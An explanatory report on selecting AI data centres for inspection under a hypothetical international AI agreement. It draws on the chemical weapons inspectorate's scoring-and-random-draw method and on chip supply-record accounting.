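# Choosing which AI computing sites to inspect: risk indicators, intelligence and random selection

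## Why inspectors must choose among AI computing sites

Parties to an international agreement limiting the development of artificial intelligence would need a way to check on each other. Most published proposals focus on checking hardware. Training a powerful AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a handful of firms can make, and the buildings that house them use a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could therefore visit these buildings, but there are many more of them than any team could cover. Someone would have to decide which ones to inspect and defend that choice to the governments concerned.

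As of December 2026, no inspectorate for AI computing sites is known to exist. The evidence on how to choose sites comes from technical studies of AI data centres and from inspectorates in other fields, especially the chemical weapons inspectorate, which scores chemical plants and then selects among them at random.

### What a site holds and what an agreement might forbid

An AI data centre is a building, or part of one, full of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's H100. A typical server holds eight. Fast network links join the servers so that thousands of chips can work on one job, and power supply and cooling take up most of the rest of the building. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure a site's computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how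 states could enforce AI agreements, estimates that a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts (MW) of electricity and roughly 2,000 square metres of floor. A site of 100 H100-equivalents fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

One detailed draft of rules for such sites comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants to halt the race towards AI smarter than any human. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures training in FLOP, the individual arithmetic operations that chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. The limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP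 by the paper's figures. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Other proposals are looser. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, two prohibit training only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times higher. A rule also doesn't have to be a ban. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that, before deploying a model widely, developers must test how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. Bans and testing rules need much of the same checking, because someone has to establish which models, data and code the chips have been running.

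### Two questions, two kinds of visit

An inspectorate would first want to know whether all the chips are declared. A declaration is a state's or operator's formal report of its sites, chips and activities. Sites listed in a declaration are declared sites, and all others are undeclared sites. Undeclared chips can be at a declared site, for example if the operator reports 8,000 chips but runs 10,000, or at an undeclared site. If supply records show a delivery that no declaration explains, the chips in it are called unaccounted chips.

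Inspectors would also want to know whether the declared chips are used as stated. An operator could report every chip honestly and still run a forbidden training job while claiming to serve customers. Baker and colleagues similarly divide verification into checks on declared uses and checks for undeclared ones, and they count hidden data centres as undeclared uses.

A routine inspection is part of the normal yearly programme and carries no accusation. A challenge inspection takes place at a named site because a state suspects a violation there. Inspectors can rank sites or draw them at random only from a list, and undeclared sites are not on any list. Routine inspections can therefore catch cheating at declared sites, but a hidden site must be found some other way, often through intelligence, before inspectors can carry out a challenge inspection there.

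Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, of which seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. They sort the measures into about thirty categories, from tamper-proof cameras to whistleblower protection, but none of these is a method for deciding which sites to inspect.

### How many sites there are

The usual figures come from Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who estimated in 2023 that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten still use these rough estimates in 2026. The 10 MW range is a 70 per cent confidence interval, and it is probably too low because it misses some Chinese facilities and some that companies run for themselves. Both ranges also include many data centres with no accelerators, so they overstate the number of AI sites, although three years of construction have since raised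 the true number.

Recent studies give better counts of chips than of the buildings that house them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has catalogued facilities that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the remaining chips are not necessarily hidden, but an inspectorate would have no complete public list of sites to start from.

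The number of these sites that an agreement covers depends on its threshold. The table shows the 2023 estimates and how long a site of each size would take to reach the 10^24 FLOP limit, assuming that an H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations per second and that the site's chips average half of that.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Data centres this size or larger (all kinds, 2023) |
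|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 3 weeks | no separate estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 8 months | 10,000 to 30,000 |
| 16 | 16 kW | 4 years | no estimate |

A container's worth of chips could thus break the draft's central rule in well under a year, which is a reason to set the limit on unmonitored chips as low as 16. But two ordinary eight-chip servers reach that limit and a third exceeds it, so the rule would cover a very long list of places, including university laboratories and small companies as well as giant campuses. Koopmanschap and Barten give no count for anything smaller than 100 H100-equivalents.

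The threshold is also likely to fall. Better algorithms let developers reach a given capability with less computation, and better chips fit the same computation into a smaller room. Koopmanschap and Barten expect both trends to continue, and both bring more sites into scope.

An inspectorate that made 200 visits a year would need between two and seven years to visit every data centre above 10 MW once, and between 50 and 150 years to visit every one above 0.1 MW.

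Scher and colleagues' draft would address this by gathering accelerators into monitored facilities where inspectors, at least at first, have ongoing physical access. If states accept it, this would remove much of the problem for declared sites. However, it would require permanent staff at every facility, and inspectors would still have to search for chips that never arrived. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will later allow fewer inspections. Baker and colleagues think monitoring built into chips or attached to them will probably remain possible to circumvent until research has advanced a good deal. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely on human inspectors, who can cover only a limited number of sites.

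### Three ways to choose

The simplest rule is to visit every site. Nobody can complain of being singled out, and the rule may be practical for an agreement that covers only the very largest data centres. But a yearly visit is a weak check on a site that can exceed the limit in two days, unless inspectors can read reliable records of what the chips did between visits.

Drawing sites at random gives each the same chance of inspection. Operators cannot predict the draw or change their odds, and selection implies no suspicion. The weakness is that few visits would go to large sites, because small ones vastly outnumber them. On the 2023 estimates, if inspectors drew at random from all data centres above 0.1 MW, at most 13 in every 100 visits, and perhaps only one, would be to a site above 10 MW.

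To weight sites by risk, the inspectorate uses what it already knows about them. An indicator is any recorded fact about a site that raises or lowers its chance of inspection, and a risk score combines a site's indicators into one number. The inspectorate can then inspect the highest-scoring sites first, or it can use weighted random selection, a draw in which every site can come up but those with higher scores come up more often. A random floor, a minimum chance of inspection for every site whatever its score, keeps any operator from feeling entirely safe.

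Risk weighting depends on the quality of the indicators, and when violations are rare, even a good indicator can mark mostly compliant sites. Suppose 10 of 10,000 sites are in violation, a base rate of one in a thousand. An indicator that marks nine of the ten violators and 5 per cent of the compliant sites would produce about 500 false alarms along with its nine correct hits. Fewer than two in every hundred marked sites would be in violation.

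Whether that is a failure depends on how the inspectorate uses the mark. The mark would not justify a public accusation, but it is very useful for choosing routine inspections, because inspectors are nearly 18 times as likely to find a violation at a marked site as at one drawn at random. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true base rate of violations because the agreement does not exist, but the pattern holds wherever violations are rare.

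### Capacity and suspicion

Indicators measure two different things that are often confused. Capacity indicators, such as the number of chips, measure how much harm a violation at the site could do. Suspicion indicators, such as a gap in the site's records, measure how likely a violation is.

Two sites can deserve inspection for unrelated reasons. A campus with 100,000 accelerators and flawless paperwork is probably compliant, but a violation there could do enormous damage. A violation at a rented hall with 200 accelerators could do much less damage, but an operator who cannot explain where a third of them came from looks much more likely to be hiding something. A single score may rank these sites side by side, and anyone who sees only the score cannot tell which kind of case each one is or what inspectors should look for there.

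The same record can be a capacity indicator or a suspicion indicator, depending on whether inspectors compare it with what the operator has declared. An electricity bill showing 10 MW is a capacity indicator because it shows that the site is big. If the operator has declared 2,000 H100-equivalents, which should draw about 2 MW, the bill is also a suspicion indicator, because something else in the building is using the other 8 MW.

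Governments would also react differently depending on why a site was chosen. If a site is chosen for its size, the operator can check the reason and has little cause to resent it. Choosing a site because its records are inconsistent is close to an accusation, and if the choice rests on intelligence, the inspectorate may be unable to show its grounds. Selection by capacity alone would be easier to defend, but small sites with bad records would almost never be inspected.

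### The position in December 2026

In recent months, governments have talked a lot about AI safety but very little about letting inspectors into buildings. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported that the two leaders had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents but had made no major breakthroughs. In November, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side explained how that would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

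Company audits differ from site inspections, though news coverage can make them sound alike. The Straits Times reported in *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) that AI companies agreed at the White House on 29 September to work with "independent auditors" who would assess whether AI systems behave as their designers intended. The pact is voluntary, has six signatories and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). A site inspector, by contrast, would come from another country and have a treaty right to count the chips.

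The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November, lists verification among the areas that need quick results. Its commitments cover evaluating models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers, but it does not mention inspecting computing sites.

Some political leaders have proposed steps toward international AI inspections. In September, the heads of more than a dozen governments signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an international institution able to "enable verification". The United States and China, which Scher and colleagues consider essential to any deal, were not among the original signatories. The same week, Singapore's foreign minister suggested a UN framework convention and named the International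 Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites, as one of two models for a new AI body (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). In Washington, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

One bill in the US Congress does provide for site visits. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the Senate on 25 March, and it went to committee. According to congress.wiki's summary, the bill would have the Energy Department publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre and give the department inspection and subpoena powers to verify the data. These inspections would be domestic, and the bill would give other countries no right to send inspectors.

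## How the chemical weapons inspectorate scores and draws plant sites

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds 193 countries, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply. Its inspectors visit civilian industry as well as old weapons sites, because a plant that makes pesticides or medicines has much of the equipment needed to make a nerve agent. There are thousands of such plants, and almost all are harmless. Since 2012 the OPCW has used a published formula and a computer draw to choose which of the ordinary plants to inspect, and this method is a complete working example of weighted random selection.

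### Thousands of plants, about 130 visits

The convention lists dangerous chemicals in three schedules, from nerve and blister agents in Schedule 1 to chemicals that industry uses in bulk in Schedule 3. Plants that handle listed chemicals have their own inspection rules. The formula applies to "other chemical production facilities", the treaty's term for plants that make unlisted organic chemicals in quantity. A plant is subject to the convention's checks if it makes more than 200 tonnes of these chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, according to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

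The OPCW (2025) counted 4,441 ordinary plants open to inspection in 80 countries at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 137 of them that year, or 3 per cent, and spent a little over eight inspector-days on each. At that rate, visiting them all would take 32 years. Among the more dangerous sites, inspectors visited 18 per cent of those in Schedule 2 and 39 per cent of those in Schedule 1.

The OPCW made 241 industry visits of all kinds each year from 2015 to 2019. The number fell to about 80 during the pandemic, had recovered to 200 by 2024 and was 200 again in 2025, when 130 of the visits were to ordinary plants. Member states approved 210 visits for 2026 and 241 for 2027 in a budget decision (OPCW, 2025) that gave verification €33.2 million of the €82.9 million for 2026. However, the Director-General warned in March 2026 that poor security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several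 countries might keep inspectors from completing that year's plan (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council*, 2026). The figure for 2027 may also have changed, since the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* lists an Executive Council decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft budget for that year.

### What the treaty asks for

The treaty requires the OPCW to select ordinary plants at random, while taking into account a fair geographical spread, the information it holds about the plants, and proposals from member states. States have never agreed on how their proposals should count, so the method leaves the proposals out and is still officially interim.

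When visits to ordinary plants began in 2000, the OPCW used a much cruder draw. According to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gülay and Forman, 2015), it first drew a country, giving each the same chance, and then drew a plant within it. The only plant in one country was therefore a hundred times as likely to be visited as a plant in a country with a hundred. From 2008 the OPCW drew plants in a single step, with odds that depended on how many plants a country had and what they made. The 2012 version still based the odds on these factors, but it revised the weights for different products and divided the plants into pools.

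### The score

The OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) sets out the whole calculation. Each plant site gets a score, called A15:

A15 = N^1.5 × M × G × P × A

| Factor | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| N | Production units on the site that make organic chemicals | The number of units, raised to the power 1.5 |
| M | Yearly output | 1 for 200 to 1,000 tonnes; 3 for 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes; 1 for 10,000 tonnes or more |
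| G | Main product group | 1, 3 or 7 |
| P | Units making chemicals with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 1 if there are none; 7 if there is at least one |
| A | Time since the last inspection | 1 if there was none in the past ten years; otherwise the years since the last one, divided by 10 |

Because of the power of 1.5, four units count eight times as much as one. P gets a heavy weight because the best-known chemical weapons contain these elements. Sarin contains phosphorus and fluorine, VX contains phosphorus and sulphur, and mustard gas contains sulphur. G follows the codes of an international trade classification. Medicines and pesticides are in the group worth 7, plastics in the group worth 3, and soap and fertilisers in the group worth 1. The OPCW reassigned the codes for the 2012 version so that scores would better match what inspectors had found at the plants.

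Unlike the others, M rises to 3 and then drops back to 1 for the largest producers. The OPCW doesn't explain this in its note. A likely reason is that a plant making tens of thousands of tonnes usually has equipment dedicated to one bulk product, while a weapons programme would want a mid-sized plant that can switch between products.

A site with three production units, an output of 5,000 tonnes, a pesticide business and at least one unit that makes phosphorus compounds scores 3^1.5 × 3 × 7 × 7 × 1, or about 764, if it has not been inspected in the past ten years. A site with one unit, 500 tonnes of soap ingredients, none of the three elements and no recent inspection scores 1 on every factor, so its overall score is 1. The OPCW treats a score of 100 or more as high and anything under 10 as low. If inspectors visited the first site last year, A is 0.1 and the site's score falls to 76. The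 score then regains a tenth of its full value each year.

N, M, G and P are capacity indicators, which measure how useful a site would be to somebody who wanted to make weapons. A records only when inspectors last came. No factor measures suspicion, so a site's score doesn't rise because its paperwork has gaps or an intelligence service has doubts about its owner, and a score of 764 is not an accusation against the plant's government. N, M, G and P come from the state's own yearly declaration, and A comes from the OPCW's files. The OPCW designed the 2012 revision so that states would not have to declare anything more.

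### Sorting plants into pools

The OPCW sorts plants into four pools rather than simply drawing them in proportion to their scores. Each year it ranks the plants in each country that inspectors have never visited by score and divides the list into thirds. The top thirds from all countries go into pool A, the middle thirds into pool B and the bottom thirds into pool C. Plants that inspectors have already visited go into pool D.

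Repeat inspections, which go to pool D, made up 5 per cent of the year's visits up to 2011 and 20 per cent by 2015. Of the first visits, 85 per cent go to pool A, 10 per cent to pool B and 5 per cent to pool C. For 2015, when the budget allowed 169 visits to ordinary plants, Gülay and Forman give 34 repeat visits and 135 first visits, which works out at about 115 to pool A, 13 or 14 to pool B and 7 to pool C.

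The three pools for first visits are roughly equal in size, so a plant in pool A is on average about 17 times as likely to receive a visit as one in pool C. Plants in pool C still have a small chance of being selected at random. The OPCW chose the percentages to balance targeting against deterrence.

Because the OPCW ranks plants within each country, a country whose plants all make soap still has a top third, and those plants enter pool A alongside the pesticide makers of a country with a large chemical industry. If a country has only one unvisited plant, that plant goes into pool B whatever its score, because the OPCW rounds a third of one down to zero for pool A and up to one for pool B. This is common. In the 2022 selection, the median country had one plant in pool B and none in pool A or pool C.

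### From pool to draw

Within each pool, the OPCW gives every country two sets of points:

Geographical points = 1 + ½√n

Technical points = 1 + ½√S

Here n is the number of plants that the country has in the pool and S is the sum of their scores. A country's share of all the geographical points is its geographical chance, its share of all the technical points is its technical chance, and the average of the two is its chance of being the country drawn. The OPCW then divides the chance among the country's plants. Each plant gets an equal slice of the geographical half and a slice of the technical half in proportion to its score:

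Chance of one plant = ½ × (geographical chance ÷ n + technical chance × plant's score ÷ S)

The square roots favour countries with few plants. A country with 4 plants in a pool gets 2 geographical points and a country with 400 gets 11, so a hundred times as many plants bring only 5.5 times the chance of selection. Without the roots, a few countries would receive nearly all the visits. In 2022, three-quarters of the 79 countries with sites open to inspection had three plants or fewer in pool A, while four countries had between 50 and 350.

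The treaty also limits each plant to two inspections a year. A country can receive at most three inspections a year plus 5 per cent of the number of sites it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. Both the inspections and the declared sites include ordinary plants and Schedule 3 sites together. A country reaches the maximum at 340 sites, and one with 1,000 sites can have at most 2 per cent inspected in a year. When a country reaches its limit, the OPCW reassigns the remaining visits to plants in other countries, following the order of the draw.

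The limit affects mid-sized countries too. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero lists 69 British organisations that declared ordinary plants in 2024 and one that declared Schedule 3 activity. If each had one site, the limit was six visits, which is how many Britain received. In 2025 it declared 66 and received three visits. Swings like this are normal in a random draw. Among countries with 105 to 160 plants, the 2022 plan gave two visits to some and nine to others.

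Most of the work in a draw is cleaning the data. According to Gülay and Forman, staff check the declarations, run several trial selections, look at how the results are spread across pools and countries, correct errors and freeze the data. The Director-General then runs the program once to produce the official list. In 2024, errors in the declarations still led inspectors to three ordinary plants that were not open to inspection. After 108 of that year's 200 industry visits, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declaration.

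### How well the draw finds high-scoring plants

The OPCW publishes yearly figures on how the method performs. The table compares three editions of its *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*, covering visits made in 2019 (OPCW, 2020), visits planned for 2021 (OPCW, 2022) and visits planned for 2022 (OPCW, 2023). "High-scoring" means an A15 of 100 or more.

| | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 |
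|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring share of all plants open to inspection | 16% | 22% | 22% |
| High-scoring share of visits | 31% | 37% | 40% |
| High-scoring share of plants in pool A | 35% | 34% | 37% |
| High-scoring share of plants selected from pool A | 34.5% | 38% | 42% |
| Countries with at least one industry visit, of 79 | 41 | 44 | 42 |

A high-scoring plant was thus nearly twice as likely to be on the visit list as in a plain lottery. The gain was smaller than the OPCW had hoped. Its 2011 note predicted that 54 per cent of visits would go to high-scoring plants.

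Nearly all of the gain comes from the pools. Most first visits go to pool A because the OPCW fixed that share in advance, and pool A has more high-scoring plants than the others. Within pool A, the score is supposed to guide the draw, but it made no difference in 2019 and little in 2022. In 2022, low-scoring plants made up 14 per cent of pool A but 25 per cent of the plants selected from it, while plants with middling scores made up 49 per cent of the pool but 33 per cent of the selection.

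The 2022 budget paid for 110 visits to ordinary plants, but the OPCW analysed a list of 162 so that it could compare the result with 2021. The count of 42 countries therefore reflects a longer list than inspectors had money to visit. One of the 42 had no ordinary plant on the list and was due only for a visit under the schedules.

The OPCW has judged these results inconsistently. In 2020 it concluded that the method only partly met its goals and recommended a better calculation of the odds within each pool. In 2023 it again found that the score had little effect within pools, but concluded that the method met its goals.

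### Why the score counts for so little

The published formulas explain most of this. A plant's chance has a geographical part and a technical part, and only the technical part depends on its score. Suppose that one country has ten plants in a pool, one scoring 764 and nine scoring 1, and that its geographical and technical chances are equal. The first plant gets a tenth of the geographical half and almost 99 per cent of the technical half, or 54 per cent of the country's total chance. Each of the others gets about 5 per cent, so the first plant is about 11 times as likely to be visited, although its score is 764 times as high.

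A plant's score therefore still matters a good deal within a country, but between countries it can matter less than the number of plants, because the OPCW takes the square root of each country's total score. In an invented example, pool A includes a large country with 300 plants that score 150 each and a small country with 2 plants that score 5 each.

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
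| Plants in pool A | 300 | 2 |
| Score of each plant | 150 | 5 |
| Geographical points per plant | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| Technical points per plant | 0.36 | 1.29 |

The geographical half favours the small country's plants, as the OPCW intended. The technical half also favours them, although it is meant to steer inspectors towards relevant plants. Each of the two low-scoring plants gets 3.6 times as many technical points as a plant with thirty times its score. When a country has n plants that all score s, each plant gets 1/n + ½√(s/n) technical points. A thirtyfold rise in the score therefore multiplies a plant's points by at most about 5.5, while having 150 times as many plants divides them by about 12.

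This would explain the pattern in pool A. A low-scoring plant can enter the pool only if no other unvisited plant in its country scores higher. Such countries probably have few plants, which gives each plant the best odds of being drawn. High-scoring plants have an advantage over other plants in their country. Mid-scoring plants have neither advantage if they are mostly in countries with many plants. The OPCW doesn't publish scores by country, so outsiders can't check this directly.

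The yearly limits further reduce the score's influence on which plants are inspected. In the draw for 2022, the number of plants selected in each country correlated almost perfectly (0.98) with the number of plants there. The correlation fell to 0.89 after the OPCW applied the limits and moved the surplus visits from the countries with the most plants to other countries.

The same arithmetic weakens the factor for recent inspections. A visit last year cuts a plant's technical weight to a tenth but does not change its geographical share, so an average-scoring plant's chance of selection within pool D falls by only about 45 per cent. Some states complained about quick repeat visits, and in 2019 the OPCW changed the method to make them rarer, though still possible.

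Some of the dilution arises because member states want at least half of the countries with industry sites, and preferably 60 per cent, to receive a visit each year. A draw by score alone would send most inspectors to a few large chemical producers and miss that target. The current method reached 53 per cent in the 2022 plan. The OPCW could favour high-scoring plants more strongly and still keep the spread of visits across countries, for example by leaving each country's chance of selection unchanged and dividing all of it among that country's plants by score. In the ten-plant example, the highest-scoring plant's share would rise from 54 to 99 per cent, but the other nine would have almost no chance of a visit.

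Three-quarters of the countries also have few or no unvisited plants left, and the OPCW expects that within a few years only four or five will have many. First visits will then have to go to those few countries, where the yearly limits apply, and the other countries will receive repeat visits from pool D. Most of the targeting now comes from splitting plants by score, and pool D isn't split that way.

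### What would carry over to computing sites

For an AI inspectorate, the most useful feature of the OPCW's score is that anybody with the data can recalculate it, because it rests on a few declared facts and public weights. An AI inspectorate could build a similar score from chip counts and power capacity, although operators could then calculate it too. The OPCW's figures also suggest that an inspectorate should fix in advance how many visits go to its most important sites. The OPCW did this with pool A and it worked, while the finer weighting inside the pool had little effect.

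The country rules would work badly for large AI data centres, which are concentrated in a few countries, above all the United States and China. If an agreement copied the OPCW's national thirds, a hall with 200 accelerators could be in the top third of a small country while a campus with 20,000 fell into the middle third of a large one. If it copied the treaty's limit on visits, a country with 1,000 declared computing sites could receive no more than 20 visits a year, however many of those sites were giant campuses. The chemical rules suit an industry with plants in 80 countries, but even there they have left the largest producers with most of the unvisited plants.

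The method also works only on declared plants, and a state can leave a great deal undeclared. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and inspectors questioned its declarations for over a decade. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, the OPCW gained access to people and documents, and it now believes that more than 100 locations may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme. The OPCW says its teams had visited 20 of them by March 2026.

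The greatest difference between chemical plants and AI computing sites is how long a score stays accurate. A chemical plant's products rarely change, because its reactors and pipework suit certain products and are expensive to replace. The OPCW drew its 2022 visits from declarations as they stood on 5 November 2021, so some visits relied on data more than a year old, but this would hardly matter for most plants. An AI operator can load a few hundred accelerators onto lorries and have them running in another building within days or weeks, or switch the same chips from serving customers to training a new model by changing the software, which would not alter how the building looks.

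An H100 is equally suited to permitted and forbidden work, so no factor for computing sites could replace G, which lets the OPCW infer from a plant's products what else it could make. The score would have to rely on things that change slowly, such as the power supply, and the inspectorate would have to update chip counts far more often than once a year. The score would also have to recover much faster after an inspection than the OPCW's does. A chemical plant regains its full score ten years after a visit, but a large AI site could pass an inspection and break a training limit in the same week.

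## Chip counts and gaps between declarations and supply records

The OPCW builds its score almost entirely from what states declare. An AI inspectorate could also check declarations against the sales records of the few firms that make AI chips. The number of accelerators a site declares would serve as a capacity indicator, and the difference between that number and the number implied by supply records would serve as a suspicion indicator. Using both would also discourage false counts, since an operator who declares fewer chips to make a site look unimportant widens the gap.

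### What a declared count has to contain

A chip count alone is of little use because chips differ widely in computing power. Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one Google TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and its *Diversion and resale* (2026) counts 400 of Nvidia's older A100s as 126. A site with 10,000 chips could therefore have about 3,000 H100-equivalents if they are A100s, or 23,000 if they are TPUv7s. A useful declaration would list chips by model, building and date.

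An agreement would also have to settle who declares the chips. Most frontier AI developers rent their chips, so the company using them often doesn't own them. Epoch AI estimates chip ownership and use separately, and added its estimates of use in September 2026 with *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Unless the agreement makes one party responsible, inspectors could find the same chips in two declarations or in none.

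### From deliveries to unaccounted chips

The accounting starts with the chips that suppliers delivered to an operator and subtracts every chip that the operator can explain:

Unaccounted chips = delivered − installed − spare − failed or returned − in transit

In an invented case, an operator has received 50,000 chips.

| Item | Chips | Evidence inspectors could ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered | 50,000 | Suppliers' sales records |
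| Installed | 41,000 | The declaration and a count in the building |
| Spare | 1,500 | The boxes themselves |
| Failed or returned | 1,000 | The manufacturer's receipts |
| In transit | 2,500 | Shipping and customs papers |
| Unaccounted | 4,000 | None |

Explanations for a gap need evidence, because an operator who has sold chips illegally could report them as broken or still in transit. Without proof of any of the three explanations, the gap in this example would be 9,000 chips.

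Inspectors will also have to establish how many chips operators already own when an agreement begins before they can do the yearly accounts. There will be millions, some of them second-hand. New chips are easier to account for because the inspectorate could track them from the factory.

### Innocent causes of gaps

Many gaps will have ordinary explanations, such as timing. Chip vendors record a sale when the hardware reaches their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. According to *AI Chip Owners*, installation can take weeks or months after delivery. An operator that receives 5,000 chips a month and needs two months to install them will always have about 10,000 chips it owns but isn't running. If its deliveries triple, so does that backlog. Growth on this scale is realistic, since Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data estimates that Nvidia shipped almost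 three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024.

Unsold stock also causes gaps, because it appears in production records but in no operator's declaration. Joint ventures also cause them, because a developer or an outside investor may own part of the hardware that people associate with one technology company.

Waiting helps inspectors distinguish these cases from diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. Chips that were on a ship in March should be in racks by the summer, while diverted chips will still be missing. Inspectors would have to follow each batch to see the difference. An operator's total gap can stay the same from one quarter to the next even though every late chip has arrived, because newer shipments are now in transit.

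### When a gap is bigger than the error

Every figure in the account has some error, so the gap does too. A standard error is the typical size of such an error. If the errors in the figures are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the figures' squared standard errors. Suppose the standard errors in the example are 1,200 chips for deliveries, 600 each for installed chips and chips in transit, and 200 each for spares and failures. The standard error of the gap is then about 1,500 chips, so the gap of 4,000 is about 2.7 standard errors.

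If no chips were missing and the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap at least this large would appear about once in 260 accounts. That is unusual enough to justify questions, but it isn't proof, because an inspectorate that checked 500 honest operators would expect to find about two such gaps.

The same gap of 4,000 chips is much weaker evidence at an operator with 500,000. If the error in its records grows in proportion to its chip count, the standard error is 15,000 chips and the gap is only 0.27 standard errors. If the operator instead keeps ten separate sets of records whose errors partly cancel out, the standard error is about 4,700 chips and the gap is still less than one standard error. But 4,000 chips are just as dangerous at a large operator. On the assumptions used earlier, 4,000 H100s would reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in about six days.

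Outsiders' figures for the biggest buyers are even rougher. Epoch AI's ownership *Methodology* notes that Meta said in January 2024 that it planned to buy 340,000 Nvidia Hopper chips that year, a family that includes the H100. The research firm Omdia estimated that Meta bought 224,000. Meta never confirmed whether it had met its plan. The difference of 116,000 chips probably reflects a changed plan or a poor estimate, but it is far larger than many gaps that would matter to an inspectorate.

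Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud and internet companies owned 71 per cent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, so most chips belong to large operators, where this indicator works worst. Inspectors could instead draw serial numbers at random from the suppliers' delivery lists and ask the operator to show each chip or a document that explains its absence. In the 50,000-chip example, 8 per cent of the chips are unexplained, and a sample of 50 would have a 98 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At the operator with 500,000 chips, 4,000 unexplained chips are only 0.8 per cent of the total, and inspectors would need a sample of about 375 for a 95 per cent chance of including one. A sample of that size is still manageable, but the method works only if the delivery lists are complete and the operator cannot fake a serial number.

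### Who holds the records

No single company or government can follow a chip from the factory to the rack. The records are spread along the supply chain.

| Record | Who holds it | What inspectors could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Taiwan's TSMC, for almost all advanced chips | How many chips exist |
| Advanced packaging, which joins a chip to its memory | Mostly TSMC | How many finished accelerators exist |
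| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | A second check on the total |
| First sale | Nvidia and other chip designers | The first buyer, often a server maker |
| Server assembly | Companies such as Supermicro and Dell | The next buyer and a delivery address |
| Customs | National customs agencies | The importer, the date and the declared value |
| Resale | Brokers and resellers, if they keep records | The current owner |

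Factory records are useful for checking the total number of chips. If memory makers had supplied enough for 12 million accelerators and chip designers reported 11 million sold or in stock, the other million would need explaining, although those figures would not show who had them. Outsiders can do only a rough version of this check. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip components uses TSMC's revenue to estimate how many wafers it made, then adjusts for manufacturing delays and for chips made but not yet sold. Inspectors with access to the firms' order books would not need such estimates.

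Records get worse towards the end of the supply chain. Nvidia often sells through server makers and distributors, so its records may not identify the final owner. A customs form may show what crossed a border, but the importer can then move the goods again. Resellers and shell companies make the chips even harder to trace.

Published proposals concentrate on the early part of the chain. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven include a registry of chip locations and six would track production, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking new chips feasible for now because so few firms are involved and states could halt production in the worst case. Tracking new chips would not cover those that firms sold before the agreement.

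### How much outsiders can trace today

Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78 per cent, to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming a company. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller known firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

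The 20.2 million units called chips are almost certainly H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the same total in that unit.

"Traced" also overstates what Epoch AI did, because it didn't follow shipments to their buyers. It took Nvidia's statements that about half of its data-centre revenue came from its largest customers, divided that revenue among them using analysts' estimates, and checked the result for Microsoft and Meta against their capital spending. This method is sensible for estimating market shares, but it could not reveal that one operator was missing 4,000 chips. The ownership figures also don't account for smuggling, so a chip may still be counted under its first buyer, or among the unknown owners, long after it has gone to China.

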